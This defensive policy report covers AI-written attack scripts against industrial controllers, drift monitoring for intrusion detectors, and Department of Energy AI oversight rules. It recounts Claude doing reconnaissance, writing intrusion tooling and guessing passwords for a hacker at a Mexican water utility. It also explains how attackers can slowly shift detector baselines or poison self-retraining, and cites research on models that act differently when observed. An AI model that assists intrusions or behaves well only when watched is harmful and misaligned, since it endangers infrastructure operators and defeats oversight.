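Most of the advice would have been the same if people had written the scripts. The agencies told owners to list every S7 controller, disconnect controllers from the internet, install patches, set passwords, and require two-factor authentication for remote connections. They also recommended one-way gateways, which let readings leave a plant's network but let nothing in. Garcia noted that the agencies did not suggest using AI for defence.

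Listing the controllers can be hard because outside companies often install and maintain industrial equipment, and they may leave a remote connection open for their own convenience. The agencies warned that owners "may not realize" their systems are exposed. Proctor went further and told Greig that most PLC users do not know, but the advisory contains no figure to support "most".

A search for known malware could miss these scripts because they are disguised as engineers' tools. The agencies therefore advised owners to record a baseline of legitimate behaviour and look for departures from it, such as a command from a computer that engineers do not use, or a setting changed at 3 a.m. with no work order. Comparing activity with a baseline should work better on a plant's control network than on an office network, because on a control network the same few machines tend to exchange the same few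 messages all day.

Before recording a traffic baseline, owners should compare each controller's software and control program with a trusted copy, because traffic from hackers who are already connected would become part of the baseline. Work orders are also a useful separate record, since an attacker who has taken over a controller may not be able to forge one in the maintenance office.

### The case that AI lowers the knowledge needed

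The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. Obscurity used to give these systems some protection, because a hacker who knew office networks still had to learn unfamiliar equipment, its programming software and the process it controlled. Proctor argued that AI now lets people produce scripts they could not have written themselves, and that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time".

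In the Mexican break-ins, the hacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the results. In January 2026 the hacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, and told Claude to gather information about it. Dragos found no sign that the hacker knew much about industrial systems or had set out to attack one. Within a few hours, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the utility's operational technology, recognised its importance without any special briefing, and suggested a way in.

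Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for working inside the victims' networks and kept repairing it when parts failed. Tests also suggest that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the kind of PLCs water utilities use, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026).

### The case that weak protection did most of the work

The attack in Monterrey failed at the login page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the hacker reached the operational technology. All the techniques were already public. Dragos concluded that AI had made it easier for intruders to notice industrial systems but had not given them new ways to attack.

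Siemens told Starks that the August advisory described no new flaws in its controllers, only new techniques for exploiting "potential misconfigurations". It also said it had not seen an increase in attacks. Siemens has a commercial interest in blaming its customers' settings, and it might not hear about intrusions its customers had missed. But its main point is consistent with the agencies' account, in which the hackers looked for controllers that were already easy to reach. The hackers' scripts also relied on a free software library that could already communicate with S7 controllers, so AI was not needed for that part.

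Hackers have also compromised industrial controllers without AI-written scripts. In a campaign that began in November 2023, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 controllers and replaced their programs with malicious ones. In 2026, Iran-linked attackers connected to misconfigured PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software, which any plant engineer might use. The agencies reported operational disruption from that campaign but none from the AI-written scripts in August.

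ZionSiphon's code looks dangerous but does nothing. Dragos judged that repairing it would take months of research into desalination and the particular plant, and probably a break-in to collect information. A model may be able to describe how desalination works in general, but it cannot identify which number in one plant's controller sets the chlorine dose unless someone obtains that information.

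### Weighing the two cases

The disagreement is partly about which attackers to count. Suppose a plant cannot patch a new flaw until its next planned shutdown, 182 days away. A specialist who needs 30 days to write the exploit has 152 days to use it. If AI reduces the work to one day, the specialist has 181 days, only 19 per cent more.

Without AI, the plant has no exposure to a hacker who can't write the exploit. If AI can produce the exploit in a day, the plant is exposed to that hacker for 181 days. Provided that the controller is reachable and the script works, AI therefore greatly increases the danger from non-specialists, while adding little to the danger from specialists.

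Weak protection probably explains more of the August campaign than AI does, because disconnecting the controllers from the internet would have stopped the scripts whoever or whatever wrote them. AI may not stay a minor factor, however. Dragos analysed ZionSiphon in March 2026, and the Mexican break-ins ended in February. Models have improved considerably since then, so these two cases are weak evidence of what a hacker could do by December.

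The August hackers were also collecting the kind of information that ZionSiphon's author lacked. Proctor told Starks that someone who has mapped a controller's data understands the process and knows "what an operator would fail to notice". That may overstate how much an attacker can learn from the controller's memory alone, since the numbers may be unlabeled. But reading a controller for months would give an attacker a much better start than guessing.

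### Reactors, accelerators and cooling water

The national laboratories run a lot of industrial equipment. Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge operate research reactors, Fermilab operates particle accelerators, and large sites have their own power distribution, water systems and cooling plants. The agencies did not name a laboratory among the targets, but the NSA (2026) urged owners of national security systems in particular to act when it announced the advisory. It mentioned the Department of War and defence contractors, but the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories also have national security systems.

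Reactors normally have separate protection systems that shut them down if ordinary controls fail, so an attack on a PLC is more likely to damage equipment or delay research than to release radiation. Staff should still check how separate those systems are, because the August list of targeted models includes safety controllers, which are designed to stop equipment before it does harm.

Cooling may be a more practical target. A classified supercomputer can be on a network with no outside connection but still depend on chilled water from a plant whose controllers are on a less protected network. An attacker who stopped the chillers would learn no secrets but would force the machine to shut down, perhaps weeks into a calculation. Open laboratories also have more trouble defining a baseline for normal commands, because an accelerator's settings change from one experiment to the next. Unusual commands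 are therefore a less reliable sign of attack there than at a water utility.

A laboratory's threat model should also allow for an intruder whose aims change. The hacker in Mexico was stealing government data when Claude identified the water utility's control gateway as a valuable target. An AI agent could likewise point out the cooling plant to an intruder stealing a laboratory's unpublished papers. The laboratory therefore needs to monitor the connections between its office and control networks, even if no known group has shown interest in its machinery.

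An attacker who tampers with a PLC can also mislead an AI model without accessing the model. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to predict pump failures from the temperatures and vibrations that a controller reports. If an attacker makes the controller report normal values, the model will predict that a failing pump is healthy, and retraining on those values would then damage the model itself. A second sensor that bypasses the controller would give staff independent readings to compare with the reported values.

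The same problem affects tools that laboratories build for others, such as Sandia's system for detecting attacks on the electricity grid. A detector that treats every reading from a substation's controllers as accurate can miss an attacker who has changed the readings, so its designers need to test it with controllers that send false readings as well as with broken equipment.

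## Detecting drift in a deployed model: the NIST study and a worked example

A model's inputs can change because an attacker falsifies a controller's readings or because an engineer fits a better sensor. Either change can make the model less accurate, and laboratory staff have to notice it while the model is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US standards agency NIST, found wide agreement that deployed AI needs monitoring but described the best practices and validated methods for doing it as "nascent". Simple ways of detecting drift do exist, and a network intrusion detector illustrates how they work and where they fail.

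### What NIST collected

The study came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems. CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. Staff from more than ten agencies took part in all. The report lists eight agencies at the federal workshop, not including the Department of Energy. CAISI staff also read 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme.

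The NIST study groups monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its servers and software keep running. Human factors monitoring examines how people and the system affect each other. Security monitoring checks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring checks for breaches of laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring tracks wider effects on people. The categories overlap. Poisoned training data is a security problem, but the first sign of it may be a fall in accuracy, and the people who track accuracy may not work with the security team.

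Rao and colleagues catalogued problems but did not test any monitoring method, measure how common each problem is, or work out which matters most. The number of comments on a subject partly reflects who came to the workshops. The study focused mainly on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues say the concepts also apply to other machine learning. Federal rules already require agencies to monitor some of their AI, so laboratories cannot wait for the methods to mature.

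### What practitioners find hard

Several of the problems concern measurement. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and complained that they lacked good ground truth. One paper in the review describes correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Electricity meters soon show whether a demand forecast was right, but the operators of an intrusion detector may never learn which attacks it missed.

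Participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when a model departed from its baseline, and some asked whether anyone had set a baseline. One said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. A laboratory can make this plan without new research by deciding who will investigate an alarm and who may switch the model off.

Scattered logs slow the investigation. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the evidence may be split among the logs of the model, the software tool it used and the file server. If the clocks on these systems disagree by a few seconds, staff may be unable to tell which command came first. When several agents work at once, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

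The workshops used "feedback loop" broadly, to mean the ways people and AI systems change each other. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in people's behaviour caused by using the system. Suppose security analysts learn that a detector's low scores are nearly always right, and stop opening those cases. They will then record a low-scoring attack as harmless without looking at it, and their verdicts will no longer be independent ground truth. Hiding the scores from analysts while they label a sample of cases would help.

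Deceptive behaviour is mainly a problem with language models and agents. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that a model might cooperate while observed and pursue other aims when it is unlikely to be caught. This is not a realistic worry for an ordinary intrusion detector, which only turns measurements into a score. Staff usually record an agent's baseline of normal behaviour during a trial, and if the agent has detected the trial, the baseline describes only how it behaves when watched.

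### Freezing a baseline and measuring change

A hypothetical laboratory has a detector that scores every network connection from 0 to 100 and raises an alert above 90. Before relying on it, staff choose a reference period of perhaps four weeks and check that no intruder was active during it. They save the distributions of the scores and of each input, such as connection size and destination, along with a copy of the model and test cases with known answers. All of this should be stored where the retraining software cannot overwrite it.

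The reference period needs to cover the normal range of activity at the site, so a laboratory with an accelerator may need separate baselines for experiments and maintenance shutdowns. When the laboratory installs a new version of the model, it needs a new baseline for the model's scores, but the old baseline for the inputs is still valid.

Each week they compare current traffic with the frozen record. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the people in a credit model's training data. Staff divide a measurement into bins and calculate

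PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

where p is a bin's share of the baseline, q is its share now, and the sum runs over all the bins. If a bin has not changed, its term is zero. If it has, (q − p) and ln(q/p) have the same sign, so the term is positive and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes a widely used rule of thumb from the credit industry: a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more indicates substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, puts the upper limit at 0.2, but none of these numbers was derived from network traffic.

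Suppose that 20 per cent of the laboratory's connections go to outside cloud services and 80 per cent go elsewhere. The cloud share then grows by two percentage points a week for ten weeks. In week ten the comparison with the frozen baseline is

(0.40 − 0.20) ln(0.40/0.20) + (0.60 − 0.80) ln(0.60/0.80) ≈ 0.139 + 0.058 ≈ 0.20

A laboratory that compares each week only with the week before would get very different results.

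| Week | Cloud share | PSI against previous week | PSI against frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.0024 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 28% | 0.0020 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 32% | 0.0019 | 0.076 |
| 7 | 34% | 0.0018 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0017 | 0.196 |

The PSI against the frozen baseline passes 0.1 in week seven, while the week-on-week PSI stays far below that throughout. For small changes, the PSI grows roughly with the square of the change, so the values for ten small steps sum to far less than the value for one step of the same total size. Here the ten weekly values sum to only 0.02. Even the frozen comparison is not very sensitive, since the share has doubled by week ten and both rules of thumb still class that as a minor change.

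A statistical test can replace the rule of thumb. With suitable scaling, the PSI of two samples from unchanged traffic follows a chi-square distribution, so staff can calculate how large a value chance alone would produce. At a million connections a day, each of the week-on-week changes in the table is more than a thousand times the usual 5 per cent significance limit. The test would therefore catch the slow growth, but it would also flag every public holiday. It also assumes that connections are independent, although a single download may open hundreds at once. With this much data, a significant result shows that traffic has changed, which staff could already assume, but not whether the change matters.

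*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that one small bin can dominate the total and set off a false alarm. If a bin was empty in the baseline and now contains a single connection, the formula gives infinity, so staff have to merge rare bins or watch them separately.

The index also barely changes when attacks increase. If malicious connections rise from 100 in a million to 1,000 in a million, and all of them fall in a bin of their own, the PSI is only about 0.002. The PSI measures whether traffic still resembles the detector's training data, and traffic that includes an intruder can easily do so.

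Staff should run the same calculation on the detector's scores. If an input changes but the scores don't, the detector may not depend much on that input. If the scores change while each input looks steady on its own, the combination of inputs has probably changed. For example, large transfers that used to happen by day may now happen at night.

### Why some drift is invisible without labels

All these comparisons look for changes in P(x), the distribution of inputs. They cannot detect a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and correct answers, if P(x) stays the same.

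Suppose a server sends 40 gigabytes to a partner university at 2 a.m. every night. For a year this is a backup. Then an intruder takes over the receiving machine. The connection's size, time, destination and account stay the same, and only y changes, from "harmless" to "theft". The detector calculates its score from the inputs x, so the score also stays the same, and no statistic based on inputs and scores can distinguish the theft from the backup. Somebody has to find out what happened to the data, perhaps by phoning the university.

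In practice, detection is often easier than this, because a change in the relation tends to come with some change in the inputs. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and industry articles in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and found that engineers use changes in inputs and predictions as stand-ins when they lack ground truth. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and report that people who run such systems caution that some shifts do no harm and some failures produce no detectable shift.

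Laboratories therefore need labelled cases, and how they choose them matters. If 100 connections in a million are malicious, a random daily sample of 1,000 will include a malicious one only about one day in ten. Checking alerts shows staff how many are false but cannot reveal an attack that raised no alert. In malware detection, according to *Trident* (2026), experts usually label selected new samples from time to time and add them to the training data. Staff often select the samples that look least like the old ones. This finds novel attacks better than random sampling does, but it would miss the stolen backup because it looks like all the earlier backups.

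Staff can measure missed attacks directly by replaying a fixed set of recorded attacks that they keep out of retraining. If the detector normally catches 99 per cent, it should miss about two out of 200. Seven or more misses would happen by chance less than 0.5 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a real decline. If the true detection rate had fallen to 90 per cent, the detector would miss about 20. However, replays cover only known attacks.

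Without such checks, a detector can get much worse while appearing to do well. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four types of malware detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and then tested the detectors on later years without retraining them. The LightGBM detector missed less than 2 per cent of the malware in the held-back months, but 51 per cent in 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent from 2018 onwards. Over the same periods its false-alarm rate fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent, so an operator who judged it by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

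Few laboratories would go a decade without updating a detector, so this is close to a worst case. Performance also varied widely between years and partly recovered from 2019 to 2022. The labels came from antivirus programs, and Haque and colleagues discarded apps that only one to three programs had flagged, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. But performance had already fallen sharply by 2016 and 2017, only two or three years after the training data, which is a realistic age for a model that has not been updated.

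Retraining does not guarantee safety either. *CITADEL* (2025), which also uses *LAMDA*'s apps, compares two detectors that keep learning from newly labelled samples. From 2017, one of them increasingly classified harmless apps as malware. It missed almost no malware as a result, but an operator could not have trusted its alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

The laboratory's detector handles a million connections a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless traffic. That sounds excellent, and it produces

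0.99 × 100 = 99 true alerts

0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only 9 per cent of the alerts are real. At ten minutes each, checking every alert would take 183 hours a day, the work of about 23 full-time analysts. The share of real alerts is low because attacks are rare, which the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson identified decades ago as a basic obstacle to intrusion detection. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large organisation in which about one alert in 10,000 was connected to a real attack, so the 9 per cent in this example is high.

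Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would make about half the alerts real. Raising the alert threshold above 90 might achieve this, but the system would miss some attacks, possibly most of them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this trade-off in a simulated company network with 415,040 events a day. Rules that matched single events against known bad patterns found 73 per cent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms, the same rules found 1 per cent. A system that combined weak signals from linked people, devices and services found 65 per cent with no more than one false alarm a day.

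The simulation favoured such a system because every layer of the network kept complete logs with matching identities. Canale also ran the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contained 1.05 billion events and included a known red-team exercise. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the detectors found red-team activity only once. The records came from a single source and had no identity tables to link them to other data. Rao and colleagues had heard about this kind of fragmented logging, and here it made a detector that performed well in simulation almost useless.

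In Canale's tests, a language model allowed to dismiss alerts without restrictions removed 90 per cent of the false positives but also dismissed between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks. At those rates, the laboratory's analysts would have a manageable queue, with 100 false alerts instead of 1,000, but they would see only 55 to 68 of the 99 true alerts.

Drift can quickly make the false-alarm problem much worse. Canale trained a neural network to pick out suspicious programs from their raw bytes. It flagged for further inspection 0.09 per cent of harmless files built with tools represented in its training data, and 29.9 per cent of those built with new tools. National laboratories write a lot of their own scientific software, some of it with unusual compilers, so a change of compiler could cause a detector like this one to raise many more false alarms. A second model, which used structural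 features of the files instead of raw bytes, performed well after the same change.

The drift monitor produces false alarms too. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) sets each monitor's threshold at the level that 95 per cent of calibration periods stayed below. A laboratory that monitored 40 separate inputs this way, checking each once a week, would get about two false drift alarms every week even when nothing was wrong. One remedy is to act only when a measurement stays above its threshold for several periods in a row, as one of the detectors in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) does. This delays the alarm, which matters little for a slow change in cloud use but a great deal for an intrusion that takes three hours.

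### Diagnosing the cause, then retraining or rolling back

The PSI does not show why the cloud share passes the threshold in week seven. Leest and colleagues describe a similar problem at an online shop, where a fall in page visits by younger customers could have come from a competitor's sale, a fault in the data or an advertising campaign aimed at older customers. They argue that engineers need information from outside the model to choose between such explanations.

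At the laboratory, the growth might come from a visiting team that will leave in a month, in which case staff can wait. If it comes from a permanent move to cloud storage, the detector probably needs retraining. A software update might also have started recording internal connections as external ones. Staff should then fix the recording fault and not retrain the detector, because retraining would teach it to treat the faulty data as normal. If the trouble began on the day a new version of the detector went live, they should roll back to the saved copy. In most of these cases, staff could find the cause sooner by checking purchase records, software change logs and a list of visiting teams than by using a more sophisticated statistic.

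A retrained model should not go into service automatically, because it may be less accurate than the one it replaces. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared retrained detectors with the original on three public collections of network traffic, using balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on attacks and its accuracy on harmless traffic. The original detector was trained on 2,000 examples of each class. When traffic had not changed and a false drift alarm led to retraining on only 512 examples of each class, balanced accuracy fell by 1.7, 0.65 and 0.24 percentage points in the three collections. Replacements trained on 2,000 examples did about as well as the original.

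When traffic had drifted, even the replacements trained on 512 examples beat the old detector, by 8.9, 2.1 and 1.4 points. The researchers also replayed 13 sequences of real traffic in their original order, and installing every replacement never did worse than keeping the original detector. So retraining is usually right when the drift is real, and the danger is retraining on little data after a false alarm. The researchers found that comparing the old and new models on as few as 32 labelled connections helped in the false-alarm case, but did not help on average when both models had learned from similar amounts of data.

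Thirty-two connections are too few to show whether the new model has lost the ability to detect a rare attack. The 200 recorded attacks are a better check. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss among the ways an update can create a vulnerability, since an attacker may return to a method that the previous version would have caught.

### How an attacker can move the baseline

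In security, ordinary change is hard to separate from hostile change because attackers respond to the detector. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls drift in this field "permanent, partly adversarial". *Trident* cites evidence that malware developers submit early versions of their malware to public scanning services and keep editing them until no scanner flags them. This testing causes the defenders' data to drift.

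A more ambitious attacker can shift what the detector regards as normal, as the foreign group did in the NSA's story. In the cloud example, a laboratory that compares each week with the previous one never sees a PSI above 0.0024, so an attacker could create the whole change without setting off an alarm. The attacker could also move faster. Increasing the share from 20 per cent to 33, then 48, then 63 in three weekly steps gives PSI values of 0.088, 0.094 and 0.092, all below 0.1. The last week's PSI against the frozen baseline is 0.82.

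The volume of genuine traffic again limits what the attacker can do. Raising the cloud share of a million daily connections from 20 to 40 per cent would take about 333,000 extra connections a day. On a maintenance system with 1,000 connections a day, 333 would be enough, and they would hardly change the figures for the whole site. Leest and colleagues note that ordinary failures also often affect a small part of the data and disappear in the overall average. The laboratory can keep a separate baseline for each sensitive system, but each one adds false drift alarms.

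With a frozen baseline, harmless changes accumulate until every comparison fails and staff stop paying attention. It makes sense to use a rolling comparison to catch sudden faults and a frozen one to catch slow change, and to replace the frozen baseline only after people have checked a labelled sample. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) supports this approach, describing abrupt drift as the easiest kind to detect and gradual drift as needing methods that draw on earlier knowledge of the data and the model.

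Retraining a detector on its own unreviewed verdicts creates a reinforcing loop that helps attackers. Each week the laboratory's detector produces about 693 true alerts and 7,000 false ones. If the retraining software labels every alert as an attack, 91 per cent of its new examples of attacks are harmless traffic. It also labels everything below the alert threshold as harmless. Suppose an attacker finds a method that the detector catches only 60 per cent of the time, and uses it for all 100 malicious connections a day. Then 280 attacks a week enter the training data labelled "harmless", which poisons the data without any tampering by the attacker. The next version of the detector catches fewer of these attacks, so even more are mislabelled the following week.

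There is some evidence that this happens. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite an experiment in which a self-updating malware detector got worse as it trained on its own unverified labels. In *ADAPT* (2025), a self-updating system called Insomnia was fairly stable for the first two years of Android app test data and then declined sharply. The same process could explain this decline, but the apps were also changing. Neither experiment involved an attacker deliberately exploiting the updates, which would presumably speed up the damage.

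CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that hardening a model against such manipulation often means stopping it from using some informative patterns, which makes it less accurate on new malware. Persistent attackers can then look for whichever weakness the defenders chose to accept. CSET recommends combining different kinds of defence, including some that do not learn. For example, a fixed rule that no maintenance system may contact an outside address would block the attacker's 333 extra cloud connections, however the detector classified them.

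### Telling an attack from ordinary change

A drift alarm alone is weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) used poisoned training data to test detectors for networks of connected devices, and checked whether drift alarms coincided with the poisoned samples. None did when the attack used false labels, and few did when it used noisy data. In one noisy-data trial, only one of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned sample, possibly by chance. The absence of an alarm is therefore no reassurance, and most alarms will have causes other than an attack.

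One real difficulty for the attacker is having to get past both the detector and the drift monitor. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that large alterations to a malicious file were good at fooling the malware classifier but could make the file stand out to a drift monitor. Adding more poisoned samples also sometimes made the attack less successful. But some monitor designs were much easier to fool than others. Zha and colleagues also expect attackers to imitate harmless changes in traffic, which would make the alterations less conspicuous.

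Staff can distinguish ordinary drift from an attack when they have a record that the attacker does not control. If the cloud share has doubled, they can look up which machines are responsible. If the increase comes from three hundred people at dozens of workstations and began the week the laboratory signed a cloud storage contract, those people are almost certainly moving their files. An increase from six machines with no matching purchase or work order warrants an investigation. Scores clustered just below the alert threshold are another warning sign, since ordinary users do not know the threshold and have no reason to stay under it.

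Staff can also train one candidate on all the recent traffic and another on the same traffic without the suspicious source, then run the 200 recorded attacks against both. If the first candidate misses 20 and the second misses two, the suspicious traffic has damaged the detector, and staff should leave it out whether or not anyone sent it on purpose. If the scores are the same, the source could still belong to an intruder, but its traffic has not made the detector worse at catching those attacks.

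None of this would catch the theft of the nightly backup. The traffic has not changed, so there is no drift to investigate, and the two candidates would do equally well on the recorded attacks. The laboratory would have to check the receiving machine itself, or encrypt the backup so that whoever controls that machine cannot read it.

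## The Department of Energy's monitoring rules and what its auditors found

The strictest federal rules for monitoring agencies' AI apply only to AI that an agency has classified as high-impact. In April 2026 the Department of Energy removed that classification from two tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. One was Copilot for Microsoft 365, which drafts text and answers questions using a person's emails and documents. The other was Copilot Studio, which staff can use to build their own assistants and agents. The change exempted both tools from monitoring requirements that agencies had to meet by 3 April.

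### What makes AI high-impact

The requirements come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, covers AI that agencies use or that others use on their behalf. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a main basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The definition includes effects on critical infrastructure and on sensitive or classified information, which are likely to matter most at a laboratory.

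The classification therefore depends on how people use the output. Copilot is not high-impact when it summarises a staff meeting, but it could be if a safety officer relied on its summary of an inspection report to decide whether to restart a cooling plant. Having a person approve the decision does not remove the classification. A general-purpose assistant is hard to classify because hundreds of users decide how to use it.

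OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including emergency services, safety-critical functions of government facilities, and the security of those facilities. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

The Department may have been right to reclassify Copilot for Microsoft 365, since an assistant that mostly drafts emails is rarely the main basis for a decision. Copilot Studio is a harder case because its users could build an agent that acts on its own output. The change came just as the requirements were due, and the Department did not respond when FedScoop asked about it.

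The definition also fits some security risks badly. A tool with a flaw like the one Smith and Ingram described in Copilot could expose a laboratory's files even if nobody based a decision on its answers.

### What the classification requires

If Copilot had stayed on the high-impact list, the Department would have had to test it before use and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the tool's purpose, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessing it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Oak Ridge cannot inspect Microsoft's model, but OMB lets agencies test such a service by sending it questions and examining the answers.

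After deployment, agencies must still test the AI and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", in a way that can detect changes to the system, its data or its context of use. These changes include both drift and vendor updates. Agencies must also train operators, collect user feedback, provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe, and offer appeals to people harmed by the AI's decisions.

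OMB sets no frequency, baseline or minimum accuracy for this monitoring. Suppose an update reduces Copilot's accuracy on a laboratory's test questions from 95 to 90 per cent. On a test of 20 questions, the expected number of errors rises from one to two, but an unchanged model would make two or more errors about a quarter of the time. On a test of 200 questions, the expected number rises from 10 to 20, and an unchanged model would make 20 or more errors less than 1 per cent of the time. Either test could satisfy the wording of the rule, but only the longer one would be likely to reveal the decline.

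The memorandum includes deliberate manipulation of AI, such as an evasion attack, among the risks agencies must manage. It leaves the security of training data and inputs to other rules, so data poisoning falls partly under the memorandum and partly under those rules.

An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. It must also have a plan for suspending AI that is not performing at "an appropriate level", but the memorandum does not define that level. The duty to stop using a model is therefore much clearer when it lacks an impact assessment than when it is inaccurate but has complete paperwork.

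The Chief AI Officer can exempt a small, temporary pilot from the practices, or waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Waivers need annual renewal, and the agency has to report each one to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The Department waived independent review for a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons learned. FedScoop found that the inventory listed this tool as not high-impact, and such tools need no waiver. The laboratory may have been following the practices voluntarily, or someone may have misunderstood the form.

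Since the reclassification, the Oak Ridge tools have come under a weaker provision, in which OMB encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy "where practicable".

### How the Department looks for high-impact AI

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (October 2025) relies largely on self-reporting. A working group wrote a checklist to help staff decide whether a use is high-impact, and the Chief Information Officer's staff ask for it when they review technology purchases. Every part of the Department lists its AI uses once a year and identifies the high-impact ones. If the owner of a high-impact system cannot carry out the minimum practices, the Chief AI Officer decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use.

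A tool's owner usually knows the most about it, so self-reporting makes some sense. But the high-impact label means extra work for the owner, who therefore has a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. The purchasing check also comes too early to catch a new use. A laboratory might buy an AI assistant for drafting emails and find a year later that engineers consult it about pressure limits.

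The annual inventory lists AI models but does not alert anyone when one fails. If a model starts to fail at a random point in the year, the next inventory is six months away on average, and it may show only that the model exists. The Department's AI Governance Board, chaired by the Deputy Secretary, is required to meet only once a year, though its chair and vice-chair can call more meetings. The Board sets policy and resolves disputes, so a laboratory could not expect it to notice a fall in a model's accuracy.

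All the board's members must be federal employees. Staff from the laboratories can give individual advice but cannot take part in group decisions. The Department of Energy also tells the board to avoid having the same outsiders attend regularly, because this could look like favouritism. Because contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, most of the people who operate laboratory AI cannot sit on the board that governs it.

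The Department reported 340 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, according to Government Executive (2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, lists 29 of them as high-impact. FedScoop described the two Oak Ridge tools as the only deployed ones, which implies that the Department was still planning or piloting most of the others, or had retired them.

Across the government, agencies reported established monitoring for only 40 of 445 high-impact systems and monitoring in progress for 87. They left the question blank for the other 318. A blank counts as "not stated" in the register, since an agency may be monitoring a system without having filled in the form.

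The inventory can be even less informative for ordinary commercial AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf products together because listing every instance would be impractical, so the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a spreadsheet of estimated licence counts by category. An investigator could use it to learn roughly how many people had an assistant, but would need other records to find out which version of the model gave a wrong answer.

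One tool in the main inventory looks closer to OMB's high-impact list than Copilot does. Since January 2025 the Department has used Dataminr's AI to report incidents around nuclear security sites. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) found nothing in the inventory about how the Department managed the tool's risks. To find missed incidents, the Department would have to compare the tool's output with an independent record, such as each site's emergency log.

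### Exclusions for research and national security

On 29 December 2025 the Department added a policy for generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excluded basic and applied research, except research meant to develop particular applications for the Department or the country, "such as the Genesis Mission". On 28 January 2026 the Department deleted that exception in what it labelled an administrative change, so the amended policy excludes all basic and applied research.

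Suppose one team of chemists uses a language model to design catalysts, while another develops an agent that Department staff will use to schedule experiments. Neither version of the policy covers the first team, and only the December version covered the second.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 still applies to research that develops AI applications for an agency's own use, and a departmental policy cannot cancel it. The second team therefore has no duties under the Department's policy but may have some under the memorandum, and it could easily miss them if it read only the policy. Whether research is covered has caused confusion before. FedScoop calls research "a murky area" in AI inventories and notes that the Department's inventory grew in 2023 after a clarification.

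There is a reasonable case for exempting research. Scientists may retrain an experimental model every day, and an impact assessment each time would stop the work. They also tend to check surprising results by experiment. But those checks do less to protect the computers, since an intruder could use a research agent's access to copy files without affecting any result. General cybersecurity rules still apply to such an agent, although they may not have been written with agents in mind.

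The generative AI policy covers the Department's own staff at laboratories. Contractors remain mostly under existing rules, although they must follow the policy's requirements for handling data. In a footnote, OMB's memorandum quotes a legal definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors for defence research. But the memorandum also covers AI used on an agency's behalf, and the Department's inventory includes tools at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, so in practice the Department treats at least some of its contractors' AI as covered.

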